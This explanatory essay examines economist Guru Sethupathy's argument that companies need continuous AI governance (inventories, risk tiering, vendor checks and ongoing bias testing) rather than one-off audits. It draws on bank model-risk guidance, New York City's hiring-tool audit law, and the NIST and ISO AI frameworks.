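# Guru Sethupathy's case for continuous AI governance in companies

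## Who Guru Sethupathy is and what they mean by AI governance

Guru Sethupathy is an economist and software executive who works on AI governance. They use the term to mean the policies, processes and people by which an organisation keeps its AI working as intended and within the law. They founded FairNow, which made AI governance software, and now run the AI governance business of Optro, the larger firm that bought FairNow. Sethupathy argues that a company using AI needs a standing programme of oversight, not just an occasional audit. The programme would consist of a list of every AI system the company uses, a ranking of those systems by the harm they could do, checks on outside suppliers, tests that continue for as long as a system runs, and records of all of it.

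Sethupathy uses "AI governance" more narrowly than people who also apply it to laws, treaties and the conduct of the companies that build the most capable models. A typical case is an employer that scores job applicants with software it bought. The questions are who in that company is responsible for the software and how they would find out that it had gone wrong.

### Career and commercial interest

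Sethupathy was an amateur chess player at school when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and the match led Sethupathy to computer science, as Reich Pogladic (2024) recounts in *AI Governance Interview*. According to the biography on Optro's webinar page *Bridging the AI oversight gap*, they earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Stanford and a doctorate in economics at Columbia. They worked as an assistant professor of economics, published on algorithmic bias and AI's effect on jobs, and advised large companies at the consultancy McKinsey.

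Sethupathy then worked at Capital One, the American bank. Jordan (2023), in *Guru Sethupathy interview with David Green @ myHRFuture on AI in HR*, says they headed People Strategy and Analytics there from 2017 to 2022 and quadrupled the function to about a hundred people. They led both the new uses of AI in human resources and the management of its risks, according to Transform's conference biography, *Guru Sethupathy*. Having both responsibilities may have led to their later conviction that adopting AI and controlling it help each other.

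FairNow's mission broadened over time. Announcing the company in April 2023, Sethupathy wrote in *on a mission for responsible and trustworthy AI* (2023) that fairness is the core of trust, and that AI was rightly coming under scrutiny, above all in human resources. They pointed to lawsuits and to Local Law 144, New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, and judged most companies unready. By late 2024 they were presenting FairNow as a platform for governing all kinds of AI. On 22 October 2025 AuditBoard (2025), which sells audit, risk and compliance software, announced an agreement to buy FairNow. On 9 March 2026 AuditBoard renamed itself Optro (2026), keeping the same chief executive and line of business. Eight days later Optro (2026) launched Unified AI Governance, a product meant to connect a company's policies with its AI systems and the people who oversee them.

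Sethupathy sells what they recommend. They advise companies to keep an inventory, assess risks and automate compliance, and AuditBoard described FairNow's product as a registry of AI systems, risk assessments and automated compliance. When Reich Pogladic asked what a governance tool should do, Sethupathy said it should be centralised, intelligent and automated, and that FairNow's platform was all three.

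Much of the rest of the record is similar, including posts on FairNow's own site. SiliconANGLE's *As AI outpaces oversight, enterprises see smart governance as the road ahead* (2025) reports an interview from AuditBoard's conference. It discloses that the interviewing channel was a paid media partner of the event and that sponsors had no editorial control. *Scaling responsible innovation with AI governance*, a recording of a May 2026 webinar from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, is labeled "Brought to you by Optro". Sethupathy has also written a column on the EU's AI law for Built In, a technology site.

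Sethupathy's commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it does mean that these texts are good evidence only of what Sethupathy believes, not of whether it is true. That interest favours continuous governance over periodic audits. A company that commissions one audit a year has little need of governance software for the other eleven months. Optro charges for each user, according to Computer Weekly's *Risk management firm Optro opens Singapore hub*, and it earns more from a programme that many people use all year.

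### What the definition covers

In the 2024 interview, Sethupathy defined AI governance as the "policies, procedures, and controls that ensure an organization's AI technologies operate as intended". The slides for Optro's 2026 webinar, *Scaling responsible innovation with AI governance*, define it instead as "policies, processes, and people that help you ensure responsible deployment of AI". The policies include outside law as well as the company's own rules. The processes are the recurring work, such as keeping the registry, assessing risks, testing and documenting. The people category covers named stakeholders, defined responsibilities and training.

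The obvious addition to the definition is people. A procedure sets out how to do something, and a control is a check that prevents or catches a departure from the rules, such as a required approval before launch. A company can have both and still have nobody who must act when a test fails. Optro's slides list unclear responsibility as one of three common failures of governance, along with fragmented tools and a lack of continuous visibility. They also assign the work. Engineers and business units test their systems and weigh value against risk; security, risk and legal staff check them; internal auditors examine the whole arrangement; and the board is ultimately accountable. In 2024 Sethupathy already wanted a single person responsible for the programme, with a council drawn from the departments concerned, but they offered that as advice on running governance and left it out of the definition.

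The aim also changed, from AI that operates "as intended" to AI that a company deploys responsibly. Suppose an employer trains a model to imitate its managers' past hiring decisions, and the managers favoured men. The model may do exactly what its builders intended and still discriminate. The 2026 wording covers this case but is less precise. An engineer can test software against a specification, but testing whether it is deployed responsibly requires someone to first say which laws and standards count.

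Many companies already have a data governance programme, which sets rules for collecting, storing, protecting and using data. It covers where the data came from, who may see it and whether it is accurate. In *AI Governance vs. Data Governance*, Sethupathy (2025) distinguishes managing data from managing the decisions that a company makes with it. They compare this to cooking, where good ingredients do not guarantee a safe dish. For example, an employer's records on every applicant might be accurate, secure and lawfully collected, so checks on the data alone would find no problem, but the model using those records could still treat some groups of applicants worse or become less accurate over time.

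Data governance and AI governance overlap more than Sethupathy's slogan suggests. Sethupathy concedes that biased data produces biased AI, so a fault in one programme turns up in the other, and recommends building the two side by side under a common set of rules. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions about individuals, and Optro's own slides include it in their survey of AI regulation. Sethupathy nonetheless presents the GDPR as a law about handling personal information, in contrast to newer laws about the effects of automated decisions. The distinction is most useful for dividing work inside a company, so that somebody looks at the model's output as well as its input.

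A bias audit is much narrower than either programme. An auditor takes one tool, such as a program that ranks applicants, and compares how often it selects members of different groups over some period. The audit covers one risk in one system. It doesn't establish whether the tool's ratings predict good work, whether applicants' data is safe, what other AI the employer uses, or who must respond if the figures are bad. FairNow's early work was close to this. myHRFuture's *How to Ensure AI in HR is Fair, Effective and Explainable* describes the early company as a platform for auditing and monitoring algorithms and human processes. Sethupathy's later scheme includes such an audit as one of many tests.

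### The template from banking

Banks have used statistical models in lending for decades, and Sethupathy told Reich Pogladic that the way they manage them, called model risk management, is "a good template" for other industries. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after its letter number, was the main American text on the practice for fifteen years. This part of Sethupathy's case has the most credible origins, because bank supervisors had no software to sell and wrote the guidance long before today's market for such software existed.

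The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank supervisor. The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. The definition includes misuse because even a sound model can cause harm when it is used for a purpose it was not built for.

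Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. The supervisors asked them to validate such a model in three ways. Reviewers were to judge its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and variables made sense given research and industry practice. They were to monitor it in use and check whether changes in products, clients or markets called for an adjustment. For example, a model built on salaried borrowers might need one when the bank starts lending to the self-employed. They were also to compare its estimates with actual outcomes, including over a period that the developers had not used to build it.

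The Federal Reserve's expectations for bank models already included nearly every element of Sethupathy's programme. Staff who had no part in building or using a model were generally expected to validate it. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year, keep an inventory that included models under development and recently retired ones, and write documentation that a newcomer could follow. Banks were expected to validate models bought from vendors too, and to put more effort into the models that mattered most to their business.

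On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), states. Optro's slides from four weeks later name the new guidance. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the inventory, the monitoring, the checks on vendors and the principle of effective challenge, but is looser in several places.

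| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in view | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Banks should bring their policies into line with supervisors' expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model, its changes and the data |
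| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no part in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Supervisors can still act when poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking. The last row matters most for Sethupathy's argument. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks by acting in other software. The agencies excluded both from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to decide its own controls, but the guidance still covers older kinds of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The agencies intend to ask the industry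 for information on the subject. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, a consultancy's note from July 2026, still described this request as planned.

There is also a technical reason to doubt that the template extends that far. Both versions of the guidance concern models that produce quantitative estimates, and checking outcomes is straightforward when a bank can compare a forecast default rate with the actual one. A chatbot's reply to a customer can't be checked against a figure in this way. A company can still adopt the organisational habits by listing its chatbots, giving each an owner and having an independent colleague try to break them. But it will need other measurements, which the banks' long experience with credit models does not provide.

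The end of the annual minimum has a more mixed effect. It removes a precedent for reviewing every system on a fixed cycle, but Sethupathy does not quite want that. They told Reich Pogladic that governance should be "risk-weighted", with only minimal attention to low- and medium-risk uses, and the new guidance is in line with that.

### The risks in view and the case in two claims

Sethupathy is concerned with the risks a company takes on when it uses AI. Optro sorts most of them into three groups in its slides. Security and data risks include leaks of confidential information, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which divert it from its task) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Transparency risks arise when nobody can explain or reconstruct how a system reached a result. Performance and integrity risks include bias, toxic output,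 accuracy that drifts over time, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

All three involve legal exposure. According to the slides, lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. American Banker attributes this figure to a report from MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, and applies it to the United States. The increase is nearly elevenfold, but 2021 was before ChatGPT existed, when there was little generative AI to sue over. The figure shows that litigation is growing but doesn't measure an individual company's odds of being sued.

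These harms fall on the company, its customers, its staff and the people it makes decisions about. The risk that advanced AI might escape human control, or concentrate power in a few hands, is a separate subject with its own literature. Sethupathy hosts a podcast, AI Governance Watch, and an August 2026 episode with Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, dealt with misuse and the concentration of power. Part of that conversation was still advice for corporate security chiefs, and the programme that Sethupathy recommends is not designed to address those larger worries.

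They make two main claims. The first is that oversight must be continuous, because models, the ways people use them and the laws that apply all change after approval. The second is that good oversight speeds adoption, because people are readier to use AI that they trust. Sethupathy calls such oversight "a guardrail, not a gate". They say this depends on governance being done well, and grant that a disorganised programme can hold innovation back. Optro says in its slides that every company needs governance, and that the need is more urgent for regulated industries and for vendors that must prove themselves to customers.

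Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. A hospital might be right to test a diagnostic model every month even if the testing delayed every later AI purchase, and a firm might win its employees' confidence with a single well-publicised review that missed a serious fault.

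## Why a single audit is not enough

Companies have options between a single audit and constant monitoring. An employer can test a hiring tool only once, every January, or whenever the vendor changes the software, or it can keep computing the same figures for as long as the tool is in use.

| | What starts it | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off audit | A purchase, a launch or a complaint | Faults present at the time | Everything that happens later |
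| Periodic audit | The calendar | Faults that last until the next date | Faults between dates |
| Change-triggered audit | An update or a new use | Faults that the change introduces | Gradual drift, and changes nobody reports |
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing; it runs throughout | Shifts in the figures it tracks | Anything nobody chose to track |

Monitoring is rarely literally continuous. A company can log a chatbot's errors by the minute, but it has to wait until enough people have applied to compare how a hiring tool treats men and women. Monitoring is also only the measuring part of continuous governance, which also includes reviews, updated records and people who must act on the results.

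The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees being considered for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Updating the tool does not require a new audit, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bases the requirement only on the time since the last one. A lawyer might still argue that a thoroughly rebuilt tool is a new one that nobody has audited.

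Some advisers recommend more than the law requires. Evelyn McMullen of the research firm Nucleus Research told SHRM, the association for human resources professionals, that employers would be wise to commission an outside audit every time an algorithm changes. In the same article, *AI Bias Audits Are Coming* (2024), the recruitment software company Pandologic said an audit like its own could cost between $20,000 and $75,000. At those prices, a vendor that updated its tool every month and commissioned an audit each time would spend at least $240,000 a year. Companies that check their tools frequently therefore tend to run automated checks themselves.

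### From regular testing to a monitoring layer

Sethupathy was already talking about "continuous monitoring" in February 2024 and has since become more specific about what it involves. In *Leveraging AI Governance*, first published in Forbes in November 2024, Sethupathy (2025) told companies to "regularly test and monitor" their models for bias, explainability, performance and reliability, but set no interval. In August 2025, Sethupathy recommended that companies review their AI policies at least quarterly or half-yearly, but a company could update its policies every quarter without testing a model.

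In its May 2026 slides, Optro divides the work between two layers of software. The orchestration layer contains the inventory, the policies and controls, and the workflow for reviews. The monitoring and enforcement layer tests for bias, hallucinations and unreliable performance, checks security and access, and logs what AI agents do. "Enforcement" suggests the software would also act on what it finds, for example by blocking a transfer of confidential data. Optro also mentions a "translation layer" without defining it, but presumably it would turn written policies into checks a computer can run.

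The slides put humans "over the loop", whereas the 2024 article called humans in the loop an important part of good governance. Usually, a recruiter in the loop checks each rejection before it goes out, while a recruiter over the loop watches a system that sends rejections by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. The newer arrangement suits AI agents that take thousands of small actions a day. It also makes the company far more dependent on its monitoring, because there is no one checking individual cases who might notice a fault that the software doesn't track. The slides give no test intervals or thresholds for stepping in.

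### Three kinds of change

An audit result can become out of date when the system, its uses or the rules change.

The weaker claim, that systems or the conditions they are used in can change after an audit, is hard to dispute. A vendor can replace the model inside a product overnight, and even an unchanged model will be used on different applicants when the job market changes. Bank supervisors assumed this when they asked banks to monitor credit models in use. But Sethupathy gives no figures on how often deployed models drift or how far. A company choosing between monthly and yearly tests needs such figures to estimate how likely a serious shift is between tests.

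Changes in how a tool is used are harder to notice. Suppose a company buys a tool to rank applicants for call-centre jobs and a year later starts using it for managers. The software is the same, but the audit covers a different group of people. Local Law 144 allows a similar gap from the first day of use. An employer new to a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data. Those employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's question-and-answer document *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

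A change in the rules can make an audit insufficient even if its measurements are still accurate. For instance, the final rule for Local Law 144 added a requirement that audits count the people whose sex or race is unknown. An employer that had commissioned an audit under the earlier draft might have needed to add that count to otherwise accurate figures.

Not all of these premises support continuous monitoring. A company can test a tool when the vendor announces an update, and its lawyers can read a new law at their next quarterly review. Monitoring is most useful for unannounced changes, such as a shift in who applies, a vendor's unreported update or a department's new use for a tool. The strength of Sethupathy's argument for a given company depends largely on how many of its changes are unannounced.

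### A worked example

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an invented example, a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 51 of 200 women (25.5%) in January, so the impact ratio for women is 25.5 ÷ 30 = 0.85. In March the vendor updates the tool, which then selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), and the ratio falls to 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70.

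American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. The ratio alone can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. The hypothetical tool passed in January and would fail in March, but the January audit satisfies the annual rule until the following January. If the tool handles a batch like this every month, about ninety fewer women get through in the meantime.

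The next audit might not catch it either. The city's questions and answers don't set a period for audit data, though the city asks employers to explain any limit they set. If the auditor pools three batches like January's with one like March's, the tool will have selected 240 of 800 men and 195 of 800 women. The ratio is then 0.81, and the tool passes again.

Monthly monitoring would show 0.70 in March, but someone would still have to interpret it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of nine or more between two batches of 200 women more than a quarter of the time. A company that investigates every dip will waste a lot of effort, and its staff may learn to ignore the alarms. The March update makes this dip suspicious. A sensible programme would record updates next to the monthly figures and decide in advance how large a fall, over how many applicants, requires action.

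### New York's annual audits in practice

Speaking to SHRM for *New York City AI Law Is a Bust* (2024), Sethupathy objected to Local Law 144's narrow scope, its "very small fines" and its requirement to publish audit results, since the public can misread raw impact ratios. They called this "a perfect combination to elicit noncompliance". Their criticism had little to do with how often employers must audit. They expected other states to adopt rules on controls, testing and monitoring that focused less on outcomes, and spoke well of the European Union's approach, which has large fines and does not make companies publish their audits.

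Sethupathy described the scope of New York City's AI hiring law too narrowly when he said it covers a tool that a company uses to "entirely automate" a decision. The city's final rule also covers a tool whose output counts for more than any other single criterion or overrules a conclusion that people had reached. Screening also counts as an employment decision, so an employer can't escape the law just because a manager makes the final choice. FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a guide from Sethupathy's company, describes the scope correctly.

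Sethupathy was more accurate in saying that employers can easily get around the law. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give to a score. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer, White, several of whose clients set aside their audits after the final rule came out, reasoning that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. By the same logic, an employer would find that excuse much harder to use if its recruiters stopped taking part in each decision and only supervised the system.

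The fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. That isn't trivial for a small firm, but for a large one it may be less than the cost of a discrimination suit that a bad published audit could lead to.

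The city's own illustrations give some support to the complaint about raw ratios. One of them, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, which looks terrible. But that ratio is based on twelve people, three of whom scored above the median. If two more of them had, the ratio would have been about 0.56. Employers must publish the number of applicants alongside the ratios, however, and auditors may add an explanation, so a company worried about misreading can address it without withholding the results.

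*Null Compliance* is the main evidence on what employers did. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The lack of a posted audit does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, some had decided that theirs fell outside the law, and some may have audited a tool and withheld the results. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies to a given employer.

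Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had good reason not to post them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' view that lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than handing evidence to people who might sue. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

Groves and colleagues studied the law from the auditors' side in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewing 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 after sending 42 invitations. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt, auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.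 Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were, and some of the researchers had submitted comments to the city on its draft rules. But their account of the law's narrow scope matches what the lawyers said about their clients.

The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published an audit in December 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department in charge. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

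Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI, a consultancy that offers help with such audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the law makes that evidence hard for anyone to collect. The department fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

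Sources disagree on whether the department could have done more under current law. *Null Compliance* says the department lacks the power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. Enforcement may be changing, though. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

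Little of this record concerns how often employers audit. The law does not require employers to test again after an update, and the Comptroller found that the department did not routinely check whether annual audits were on time. But the missing audits have more to do with the law's narrow definition, employers' freedom to decide whether it applies to them, and an agency that waited for complaints from applicants, most of whom did not know that a tool had scored them. If the city had required monthly audits and changed nothing else, an employer that considered itself exempt still would not have done them.

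More frequent audits would not fix a flawed measurement either. For tools that give scores, the city's method compares how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of scorers could pass that test even if nearly all of them were men. Missing data can also hide a problem. In one of the city's illustrations, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but the calculation leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 25 of them were Black applicants the tool had rejected, the ratio would be 0.79.

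### Independence and publication

New York's experience therefore doesn't refute Sethupathy's case for continuous oversight, but it supports that case less than one might expect. It also points to a serious objection, which is that a company monitoring itself chooses what to measure, which results trigger an alert and how to respond. An analyst who finds that a profitable tool is rejecting too many women works for people who would rather not hear it. If nothing has to be published, applicants, researchers and regulators can't distinguish a company that tests every week from one that bought the software and never looked at it. Students could count 18 audits among 391 employers only because the law required publication, which the kind of rule Sethupathy prefers would not.

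Companies also have reasons not to examine their systems too closely. *Null Compliance* discusses "deliberate ignorance", where a firm avoids research that might expose it to legal claims. Monthly monitoring produces records that a plaintiff's lawyer may later request. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would help keep the findings confidential. This ordinary legal advice shows why companies are unlikely to disclose the results of self-monitoring voluntarily. Groves and colleagues also cite earlier research in which independent third parties tended to produce better audits than internal teams.

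Outside auditors are not always independent. An auditor may hesitate to ask hard questions when the employer chooses and pays it, and when it depends on the employer or vendor for data. Andrew Gadomski, whose firm audits hiring tools, told SHRM that a vendor should not be allowed to filter its own data for an auditor, and that there was already "a lot of snake oil" in the field. Others SHRM consulted said an auditor should not sell AI products of its own. FairNow sold both audits and software for year-round monitoring, which gave it a reason to keep an audited client happy.

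The best reply to the objection is that a company can both monitor a tool itself and hire outside auditors, because how often a tool is tested and who tests it are separate choices. In the invented example, the employer would detect the fall to 0.70 in March through its own monitoring. It could then call in an outside auditor, who would receive the complete monthly record, recalculate some of it from the raw data and check what the employer did after each alarm. The auditor would examine the monitoring as well as the tool, much as certifiers return each year to check a company's management system under ISO standards. FairNow's guide recommends something similar, with independent audits every year "at a minimum" and continued testing in between, so Sethupathy's position is better understood as a case against relying on audits alone.

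Whether companies should have to publish their audits is harder to settle. Sethupathy is probably right that a duty to publish discourages some companies from auditing, and the scarcity of bad results in New York fits that view. But without publication the public has to take the company's word. As a compromise, employers could file full results with the regulator and publish only a short statement of which tools they use and when an outsider last tested them. That would have given the department the list of audits it never had and kept people from misreading companies' raw ratios. Applicants would still not learn how a particular tool treats people like them, though the law was partly meant to give them that information.

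## The parts of the programme and how they fit NIST and ISO

Testing is one of eight steps that Sethupathy set out for companies in November 2024. The others are to list the company's AI, assess the risk of each application, assign roles, follow changes in the law, keep documentation, manage vendors and train staff. Assigning roles, tracking legal changes and training staff support the other five steps, which make up the core of the programme. For example, an inventory entry is of little use if the person responsible for it has left or has never heard of the relevant law.

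Two public frameworks include much the same tasks as Sethupathy's programme, and one of them appeared in January 2023, three months before he announced his company, FairNow. The tasks also appear among the core features in FairNow's entry in a catalogue of AI tools, OECD's *FairNow*, but the overlap with the frameworks makes it less likely that he drew up the programme to match the product.

### The two frameworks

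That earlier framework is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations use it voluntarily, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. It has four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture of the whole organisation. Under Map, a company works out what a system is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests for those harms and tracks them, and under Manage, it decides which to deal with first and acts. In the guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Lawrence (2025), FairNow's head of AI policy, counts 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome but does not prescribe a method.

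ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's whole set of policies, roles and procedures for AI. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the management requirements, from defining the system's scope to correcting its failures. Annex A adds 38 reference controls, such as keeping event logs, and Annex B explains how to carry them out. A company need not adopt all 38, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023).

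In *AI Governance Playbook for ISO 42001 Certification*, Sethupathy (2025) writes that the most significant difference between NIST and ISO for many organisations is certification. An outside auditor can certify a company against the ISO standard, whereas NIST offers no certificate. Sethupathy also says that ISO puts more weight on the organisation and its paperwork, while NIST offers so many options for each system that Sethupathy calls its companion Playbook "an AI risk management buffet". Sethupathy suggests ISO for a company that wants a complete management programme, and NIST for a team worried about a handful of risky systems.

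NIST and ISO differ less in emphasis than this suggests. Sethupathy says that most of the 38 ISO controls may apply to individual systems, and NIST's Govern function deals with the whole organisation. Lawrence advises companies using NIST to start at company level too. A company could reasonably take its management structure from ISO and look through NIST's Playbook for ways to test a particular tool.

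Neither framework had changed in substance by late 2026. NIST is revising its framework, and the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) notes that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The subcategories that call for demographically diverse teams look most likely to be affected. In November 2026, Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, still matched controls to the 72 items of the original version. ISO (2023) still lists the first edition of its standard, and the new European and British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), has the same requirements and guidance.

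NIST published a crosswalk that pairs each of its subcategories with parts of the ISO standard. The table below gives the main pairings for Sethupathy's five parts. ISO numbers without a letter refer to management clauses, and those beginning with B refer to guidance on the Annex A control with the same number.

| Part | Record it produces | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | An entry for each system and its uses | Govern 1.6 | B.4.2 to B.4.6 |
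| Risk tiering | A risk assessment and a tier | Govern 1.3, Map 5.1, Manage 1.2 | 6.1.1 to 6.1.4, 9.3.3, B.5.2 |
| Vendor oversight | The vendor's answers and evidence | Govern 6.1 and 6.2, Manage 3.1 | B.10.2, B.10.3 |
| Testing and monitoring | Test results, logs and alerts | Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1 | 9.1, 9.2.1, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 |
| Testing for bias | Results for each group | Measure 2.11 | B.5.4, B.5.5 |
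| Documentation | Policies, model cards and reports | Map 2.2, Measure 2.1 | B.6.2.7, B.8.2 |

NIST worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and its crosswalk contains errors, such as two different titles for B.3.2. The crosswalk pairs passages that deal with related matters, but a company that satisfies one has not necessarily satisfied the other.

### Inventory

An AI inventory is a central, maintained record of every AI system a company builds, buys or uses. In an article on FairNow's site, Sethupathy wants it to cover the systems, the data behind them, their uses, the people accountable for them, where they run, their risks and performance, and a log of changes. With this record, an employer could look up who is responsible for its CV-screening tool and when the vendor last updated it.

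NIST explicitly asks for an inventory of AI systems. The ISO controls that NIST pairs with this request cover the data, tools, computing power and people behind AI systems, and a company could document these for every system it knew about and still miss others. But clause 4.1 requires a company to consider the purpose of the AI it develops, provides or uses, which it can hardly do without some kind of list. Sethupathy's advice to begin the system-level work with an inventory is therefore sensible even where ISO is less explicit.

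Systems that nobody reported are difficult to find. Shadow AI is AI that employees use without the company's approval or knowledge, as when a recruiter pastes applicants' CVs into a free chatbot. Sethupathy told Reich Pogladic that the people who own or develop an application should register it, and that the technology department should control tools that anyone can open, such as ChatGPT. The department would block some sites until someone approved their use, log what staff send to outside AI services, and check the logs for personal data and company secrets.

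This would catch a lot of careless use on company equipment but miss a recruiter who uses a personal phone, and a strict firewall may drive more people to their phones. The logs also contain whatever employees typed, so a company that reads them is monitoring its staff as well as its AI.

AI features that vendors add to existing products are harder to find. Suppose an employer approved its video-meeting software years ago, and the vendor then adds a feature that summarises job interviews and rates the answers. Nobody registers the feature because nobody bought anything, and the firewall already allows the software's traffic. Sethupathy acknowledges that vendors constantly add AI to existing software and that this makes an inventory harder to build, but offers little beyond educating employees. A contract requiring the vendor to announce new AI features and leave them off until the customer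 approves them would be more dependable, though a small customer may not be able to get one.

A long inventory also takes work to maintain, and Sethupathy says some enterprises already run thousands of AI applications. ISO lets a company assess systems in groups, so the company could treat all the AI features in its office software as one entry. That saves effort, but it would put the interview-rating feature in the same entry as the spelling checker.

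### Risk tiering

Risk tiering means sorting AI uses by the harm they could do, so that riskier ones get more scrutiny. Sethupathy wants companies to assess every application mainly by the data it takes in, the output it produces, and how people use it. Writing aids and coding assistants may need relatively little documentation, while a tool built in-house to evaluate employees needs much more.

Suppose a manager asks the company's writing assistant to rank 80 job applications. The same software that was tidying up emails that morning is now helping to decide who gets a job. If the company assigned tiers by product, the assistant would still be "low". The company therefore has to assign tiers by use, with one entry for drafting and another, in a higher tier, for anything to do with hiring. If the ranking counts for more than any other criterion, New York's Local Law 144 may also apply.

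Both frameworks support this reading. Clause 6.1.1 of the ISO standard requires companies to determine risks according to a system's setting and intended use, and their impact assessments must also consider foreseeable misuse. Under NIST's Map 5.1, companies estimate the likelihood and size of each impact based on expected use and past uses in similar settings. A company could easily foresee a manager using a writing tool to save time on applications.

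However, a company can correct a tool's tier only if someone notices the new use. Low-risk tools get the least oversight under Sethupathy's scheme, so changes in their use are the least likely to be noticed. One remedy is to bar staff from using general-purpose assistants to judge people unless someone has registered and assessed that use. The technology department could search its logs for breaches, and training would make managers more likely to know about the rule.

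The frameworks leave the boundaries between tiers to the company. ISO requires it to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and to design assessments that give consistent and comparable results when repeated. Two employers could both meet these requirements and still put the same hiring tool in different tiers. A company may also be tempted to rank uses by what they might cost it. A tool that wrongly rejects people for low-paid jobs may do them considerable harm but carry little legal risk if few of them find out or sue. ISO partly guards against this by requiring companies to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation.

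### Vendor oversight

Most companies will use AI that somebody else built, and Sethupathy says they "own the risk" of deploying it. Their main tool for dealing with this is a questionnaire that a company sends to vendors before signing a contract. The current version, by Sethupathy (2026), in *AI vendor questionnaire*, has four areas:

- **Data:** how the vendor encrypts, stores and deletes the customer's data, and whether it uses that data to improve its AI.
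- **The model:** where the training data came from, how well the model performs, and what any audits found.
- **Compliance and ethics:** whether the vendor has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, and how it documents its tests.
- **Support:** what training and instructions customers get, and whether performance suffers as use grows.

An earlier, longer version from FairNow has better advice on how to ask. It tells buyers to avoid yes-or-no questions, such as whether the vendor monitors for bias, and instead ask how and how often it does so. It also tells them to request supporting documents and treat evasion or refusal as a red flag. Once the questionnaire is complete, it says, buyers still need to follow up with requests for documents, a technical demonstration or calls to existing customers. The 2026 article omits that warning, and the questionnaire looks much weaker without it.

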